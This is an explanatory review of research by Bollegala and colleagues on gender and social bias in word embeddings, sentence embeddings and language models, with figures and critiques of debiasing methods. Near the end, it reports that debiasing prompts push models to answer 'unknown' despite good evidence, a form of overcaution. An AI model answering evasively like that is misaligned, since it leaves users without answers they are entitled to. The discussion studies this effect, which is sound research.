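Kaneko and colleagues conclude that combining embeddings amplifies bias, and all five methods scored above the sources' average on WEAT. But the autoencoder scored lower than two of the sources, which each scored 1.31, and on SemBias it was less biased than every source. In these tests, averaging more sources increased the bias without clearly improving the similarity scores. The WEAT score rose steadily from 1.22 for single sources to 1.46 for all four, while the correlation fell from 0.441 to 0.417 on SimLex and barely changed on MEN (0.801 to 0.805).

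Averaging word embeddings can reintroduce gender bias even if each source was debiased first. Suppose the gender direction is (1, 0) in one source and (0, 1) in the other, and a debiased word is at (0, 1) in the first and (1, 0) in the second. The word is at right angles to the gender direction in both sources. But the word and the gender direction both average to (0.5, 0.5), so the averaged word points exactly along the gender direction. Concatenation avoids this because it keeps the coordinates from each source separate.

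Debiasing both the source embeddings and the meta-embedding gave the lowest bias in most of the experiments. The team also debiased a single embedding in three ways and combined the three versions. For GloVe, this lowered the WEAT score from 1.17 to 0.90, compared with an average of 1.01 for the three versions separately. The tests covered only binary gender.

### From words to sentences

All these embeddings are static, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence. Leading systems now use language models that take context into account instead, but static embeddings remain useful on devices with little computing power. The survey describes early work on combining sentence embeddings, including a method by Takahashi and Bollegala, but Bollegala's more recent work on sentences takes a different approach.

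*CASE* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025), short for condition-aware sentence embeddings, measures how similar two sentences are in a particular respect, called the condition. For example, a sentence about a tennis player in an orange dress and one about a player in a grey uniform should score low for "color of the dress" and high for "name of the game". CASE uses a single large language model to encode the condition, with the sentence as context. It then subtracts the vector the condition has without any sentence, much as PairDiff cancels what two words share. A small network trained on rated examples then shortens the result from 4,096 numbers to 512.

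The best of the six models in the main experiment had a correlation with the ratings of 0.339 before the subtraction, 0.376 after it and 0.749 with the trained network, so most of the improvement came from the rated examples. Zhang and colleagues write that subtraction helped in every setting, but it lowered this model's score from 0.221 to 0.170 when they encoded the sentence with the condition as context.

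The main advantage of CASE is that it takes little computation to train. In a separate comparison using another model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, CASE scored 0.716, while adapting the model itself scored 0.799. But the adaptation took over four hours on two powerful processors, while CASE's small network trained in under a minute once the embeddings were ready.

Earlier researchers had found problems in more than half of the original dataset, so Zhang and colleagues used a version that they had revised with the help of a language model. The scores may therefore reflect agreement with that model's judgements as well as with people's. The team tested CASE only in English and did not measure how it affects the social biases of the models it uses.

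## How social bias became a research focus

Bollegala's research on social bias goes back at least to 2019, when he and Masahiro Kaneko wrote a paper on removing gender stereotypes from word embeddings. Kaneko, of Tokyo Metropolitan University, was then a visiting research student at the University of Liverpool, according to the university's *ACL publication success* (2019). On 2 October that year, Bollegala gave a talk on the paper in the university's Women in Technology series. He was to take questions alongside a panel of an engineer, a philosopher and the chair of the network for Black, Asian and minority ethnic staff, according to the university's announcement, *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019).

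The University of Liverpool asked Bollegala, in an undated interview from his time as an Amazon Scholar, what problem he would like to solve in the next ten years. He named social bias, pointing out that billions of people use language systems, and said he was also interested in systems that can explain their actions.

Bollegala also wrote an article for the World Economic Forum, *Would you accept an AI system as your co-worker, or your boss?* Its one-line summary is that AI will change how people work but is "definitely not all bad". Neither the title nor the summary mentions bias. His author profile there does not list bias among his research interests. The profile probably predates his professorship, since it gives his rank as senior lecturer.

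With Procheta Sen and T. Saha, Bollegala edited the proceedings of the second Symposium on NLP for Social Good, held in Liverpool in April 2024, and wrote a report on the third in 2025. The 2024 papers that the University of Liverpool lists go well beyond bias and include work on German environmental movements and easy-to-read texts.

### The 2019 method

Debiasing means changing an embedding, a model or its prompt to reduce social bias. In *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) wanted to remove stereotypes without losing useful information about gender. For example, a recommendation system may need to associate "beard" with male words, but it should not treat "doctor" as male.

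They used lists of 223 feminine words, 223 masculine words, 1,031 gender-neutral words and 166 professions that people stereotypically associate with one gender. A small neural network, the encoder E, turns each word's original vector w into a new one, E(w). Training adjusts the encoder to reduce four losses:

- feminine: L_f = Σ (C_f(E(w)) − 1)² over feminine words + Σ C_f(E(w))² over all other words
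- masculine: L_m, the same formula with masculine words and a second scorer, C_m
- neutral and stereotypical: L_g = Σ (v · E(w))² over both of these lists
- reconstruction: L_r = Σ ‖D(E(w)) − w‖² over all words

The network C_f scores how feminine a word is, from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the loss if the word is on the feminine list, but 0.81 if it is not. In the third loss, v is the gender direction, the average difference between the encoded vectors of pairs such as "he" and "she". If v is (1, 0) and "doctor" is at (0.3, 0.8), their dot product is 0.3 and the loss is its square, 0.09. Moving "doctor" to (0, 0.8) reduces the loss to zero. Neutral and stereotypical words share this loss because both should end up at right angles to the gender direction.

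Training the decoder D to recover the original vector from the new one helps the encoder preserve the rest of a word's meaning. The total loss is a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 for the reconstruction loss and 0.0001 for each of the other losses.

The main test was SemBias, the word-pair test also used in the meta-embedding study. In each of its 440 questions, the right answer is the pair that differs in gender by definition. The table shows how often each embedding chose each type of pair. GN-GloVe is an earlier debiased embedding whose training confines gender to one part of each vector.

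| Embedding | By definition | Stereotyped | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 80.2% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| GloVe with reconstruction loss only | 82.7% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| GloVe with the full method | 84.3% | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| GN-GloVe with the full method | 98.4% | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Most of the fall in stereotyped answers on GloVe came from the reconstruction step, which does not aim to remove bias. Adding the three gender losses changed the stereotyped share by 0.2 percentage points, or one question, but produced seven more correct answers on the definitional pairs. The best overall result came from GN-GloVe, which had few stereotyped answers to begin with.

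Kaneko and Bollegala also checked whether the vectors still matched human ratings of word similarity. The usual test sets have gender imbalances, so they added counterparts to some pairs. If a set contained "baby" and "mother", they added "baby" and "father" with the same rating. They write that their method had the best scores on all six balanced sets, but the version built on GN-GloVe was best on only five. On the sixth, its correlation was 0.722, against 0.768 for GloVe with reconstruction only. Applying the method to ordinary GloVe lowered the correlation on five sets, by 0.008 to 0.027, and left the sixth unchanged. These losses were small, but the gain in debiasing was also small.

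### Using a dictionary instead of word lists

The 2019 method can only remove a bias that someone has described with lists of words. In their 2021 paper, Kaneko and Bollegala tried to avoid needing such lists by using dictionary definitions, which they assume to be objective and unbiased. Their encoder turns a word's original vector into a new one, from which two decoders must be able to recover the original vector and a vector for the word's definition, respectively. The new vector must also be at right angles to whatever part of the original the definition does not account for.

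Suppose the definition points in the direction (1, 0) and the word's vector is (3, 4). The part along the definition is (3, 0), and the method treats the remainder, (0, 4), as bias. But a short definition leaves out much of what a word means, so the remainder also contains legitimate information that the reconstruction condition has to preserve.

The premise about dictionaries is also doubtful. After debiasing, several occupations remained close to the female end of the gender direction, and Kaneko and Bollegala suspected that the definitions were the cause. WordNet, the dictionary they used, defines a homemaker as a wife whose husband earns the income, and one of its definitions of "nurse" is a woman who looks after children. Even a neutral definition can introduce bias, because its vector is a weighted average of the original, biased vectors of its words.

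The table shows some of the results before and after debiasing. Lower is better in every row.

| Test | word2vec | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: maths and art (WEAT) | 0.85 → 0.53 | 0.43 → 0.82 | 1.14 → 0.86 |
| Gender: science and art (WEAT) | 1.18 → 0.96 | 1.21 → 1.44 | 1.16 → 0.88 |
| European and African American names (WEAT) | 0.46 → 0.16 | 1.33 → 1.04 | 0.79 → 0.46 |
| Correlation with people's gender associations | 0.48 → 0.45 | 0.59 → 0.58 | 0.54 → 0.51 |
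| WinoBias gap, in points of F1 | 20.2 → 18.9 | 19.9 → 17.4 | 18.1 → 18.1 |

The racial bias scores fell for all three embeddings, which supports the idea that a dictionary can reduce biases nobody has listed. But both gender scores rose for GloVe. WinoBias measures how much better a program works out whom a pronoun refers to when the pronoun fits the stereotype for an occupation than when it doesn't. Debiasing left most of that gap in place.

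### Whether debiasing only hides bias

Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg raised a more basic objection in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), arguing that debiasing methods cover up gender bias in word embeddings without removing it. For example, suppose the first number in each word's vector represents gender, with "nurse" at (−1, 2), "receptionist" at (−1, 3), "engineer" at (1, −2) and "mechanic" at (1, −3). Setting the first number to zero makes all four words neutral by the usual test. But "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer", so a program can easily tell the two groups apart.

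Kaneko and Bollegala did not answer this in either paper. In 2019 they didn't cite Gonen and Goldberg, but they described a related finding from 2018. Researchers had trained a model to hide personal attributes such as gender, and a new classifier could still recover them from its vectors. Kaneko and Bollegala did not try this on their own vectors. In 2021 they cited Gonen and Goldberg as a reason to stop relying on word lists, but again did not test whether gender was recoverable.

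The fourth row of the table comes closest to such a test, because it covers a large set of words and uses gender associations collected from people. The correlations barely changed. Some correlation should remain because words such as "waitress" really are gendered, but the result fits the objection better than it fits the claim of accurate debiasing.

### From removing bias to trusting the scores

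By 2022 the question had become whether a good score on a bias test means less bias in practice. Intrinsic measures test for bias in a model's vectors or probabilities, while extrinsic measures test for bias in its performance on a task. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, compared the two kinds of measure in seven masked language models, including versions of BERT. They debiased each model in three ways, giving 28 models including the originals.

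Their intrinsic measures check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart. The score is the percentage of pairs for which it does, minus 50, so an unbiased model scores zero. One extrinsic measure uses a classifier to predict people's occupations from 397,340 online biographies. If it correctly identified 80% of the male surgeons and 70% of the female ones, the gap for surgeons would be 10 points. The other two test whether changing the gender in a sentence changes the model's rating of how similar two sentences are, or its prediction of whether one follows from the other.

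Debiasing reduced bias on the intrinsic measures. On the extrinsic ones, it generally reduced bias in sentence similarity but increased it in the other two tasks. The team ranked the 28 models by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if they are reversed. Before the models were trained on the tasks, only two of the nine correlations were statistically significant (0.53 and 0.30). For the biographies, all three correlations were slightly negative. After training, only one of the nine was significant (0.38).

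One reason is that models relearn bias during fine-tuning, when they train on a task. The team measured two models and their debiased versions every 500 training steps, and extrinsic bias rose in all three tasks. Masculine words outnumbered feminine ones in all the training sets, by 139,575 to 55,588 in the largest. Kaneko and colleagues note that bias increased in more of the models on the datasets with larger imbalances. But there were only three datasets, and the more imbalanced ones were also bigger, so longer training could explain the pattern equally well.

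The models are old now, and the 28 are variants of only seven, so the evidence is weaker than 28 separate models would provide. Still, the team's advice not to approve a model on intrinsic scores alone seems right. Tianhui Zhang, Yi Zhou and Bollegala later found a similar problem in systems that retrieve documents before answering. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2026) reports that these systems often amplify bias in the documents, even when the underlying model has little bias of its own.

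### Prompts instead of retraining

Developers can also adapt a model through in-context learning, which means putting instructions or worked examples in its prompt without changing the model itself. Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2024) expected intrinsic scores to be a better guide here, because the model tested is the same one that performs the task. Their paper, *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing*, appeared at a conference in 2025 under a slightly different title.

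Kaneko and colleagues compared three intrinsic tests of gender bias with three extrinsic ones on eight small models. The nine correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.25 with fine-tuning, and all were higher with in-context learning, from 0.29 to 0.44. However, with only eight models, a correlation of 0.44 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.38 to 0.87, and the nine results aren't independent because they come from the same models. They also warn against deploying models without testing them on the actual task.

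They also found that, for the same reduction in bias, debiasing through prompts harmed task performance less than retraining did. The models had at most 256 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than leading systems, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, found that standard benchmarks underestimate how much debiasing harms performance, because many of their questions have nothing to do with gender. If debiasing lowered the score by 10 points on the 5% of questions that contain gendered words and had no effect on the rest, the overall score would fall by only half a point.

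### Bias and cultural knowledge in Japanese

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?*, tested whether bias mitigation damages cultural commonsense, a kind of knowledge closely related to stereotypes. Their Japanese dataset, SOBACO, pairs questions that differ by one sentence. In one pair, Sato and Suzuki work at the same place, and the question is who is older. The bias version adds that Sato is bad with computers, so the right answer is "unknown". The culture version adds that Sato will reach retirement age first, so the right answer is Sato.

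The team wrote 72 templates on age, gender and social rank, and four Japanese crowdworkers checked them. The team then varied the names, wording and order of the answers in the 66 templates that passed, which produced 5,976 questions of each type. The bias score is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of anti-stereotyped ones, divided by the number of valid answers.

Ten language models had bias scores between 0.099 and 0.299 before debiasing. Their accuracy on the culture questions ranged from 37.3% to 66.6%, where guessing would give 33.3%. The team then tried four debiasing prompts, ranging from a simple warning to an instruction to revise the answer and remove stereotypes. The prompts that reduced bias most also tended to lower cultural accuracy most. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 75% in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 40% to 10%.

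Across all models and prompts, changes in bias and cultural accuracy had a correlation of 0.61. The correlation was 0.03 for a Japanese test of general knowledge, which the team used for comparison. Retraining one model on an existing set of bias questions also reduced its bias and its cultural accuracy.

Yamamoto and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between reducing bias and understanding culture, but much of it may come from the design of the test. "Unknown" is always the correct answer to the bias questions, but it is correct for only about 2% of the culture questions. Debiasing prompts made models answer "unknown" more often on both, which raises one score and lowers the other even if the model has lost no cultural knowledge. The general-knowledge test has no "unknown" option, so models could not lose marks that way. The results do show that the prompts make models answer "unknown"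 despite good evidence for another answer, which makes them less useful.

### What a neutral answer conceals

The bias score has a related weakness, because it can fall when a model simply answers "unknown" more often. If a model gives 40 stereotyped answers, 10 anti-stereotyped ones and 50 "unknowns", its score is 0.30. If debiasing changes these counts to 16, 4 and 80, the score falls to 0.12, but the model still picks the stereotyped answer four times out of five when it names someone. Gonen and Goldberg's distinction between hiding bias and removing it therefore applies to language models too.

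*To Compare, or Not to Compare*, an independent study by Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), suggests that this happens in practice. It found that models given a neutral option used it often, but that their remaining answers were still heavily skewed. The researchers also compared asking models to judge one option at a time, such as whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher, with asking them to choose between two, such as Mary and James. They scored gender preferences from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no preference. On one set of stereotypes taken from Reddit, ten models scored between 0.51 and 0.82 when they had to choose, which was 0.46 to 0.73 further from zero than when they judged each option separately.

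The difference disappeared when the question contained enough information to answer it. The skew also did not always favour the traditionally advantaged group. In one test where the models had to decide who should receive a benefit, they tended to favour women. A single bias score can therefore reflect the format of the test as much as the model. SOBACO uses only the comparative format.

Marcuzzi and colleagues also found that asking models to reason step by step made bias worse when the models had to choose between groups, but had little effect when they judged each group separately. This makes a model's reasoning worth testing as well as its answers. The University of Liverpool lists a 2026 conference paper on this subject by Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin, *A Multilingual Social Bias Benchmark Incorporating Thinking Processes*.

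The move to several languages and to biases other than gender also addresses a common gap in the field. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI and found that 79.9% studied gender and 82% gave no working definition of bias. Yamamoto and colleagues do define it, and SOBACO's questions on social rank cover a subject that matters in Japanese workplaces. But only 10.6% of the reviewed papers gave advice on applying their findings, and Yamamoto and colleagues also leave open how a developer should reduce bias without making a model too cautious. They did not test a prompt that both warns against stereotypes and tells the model to use cultural knowledge.
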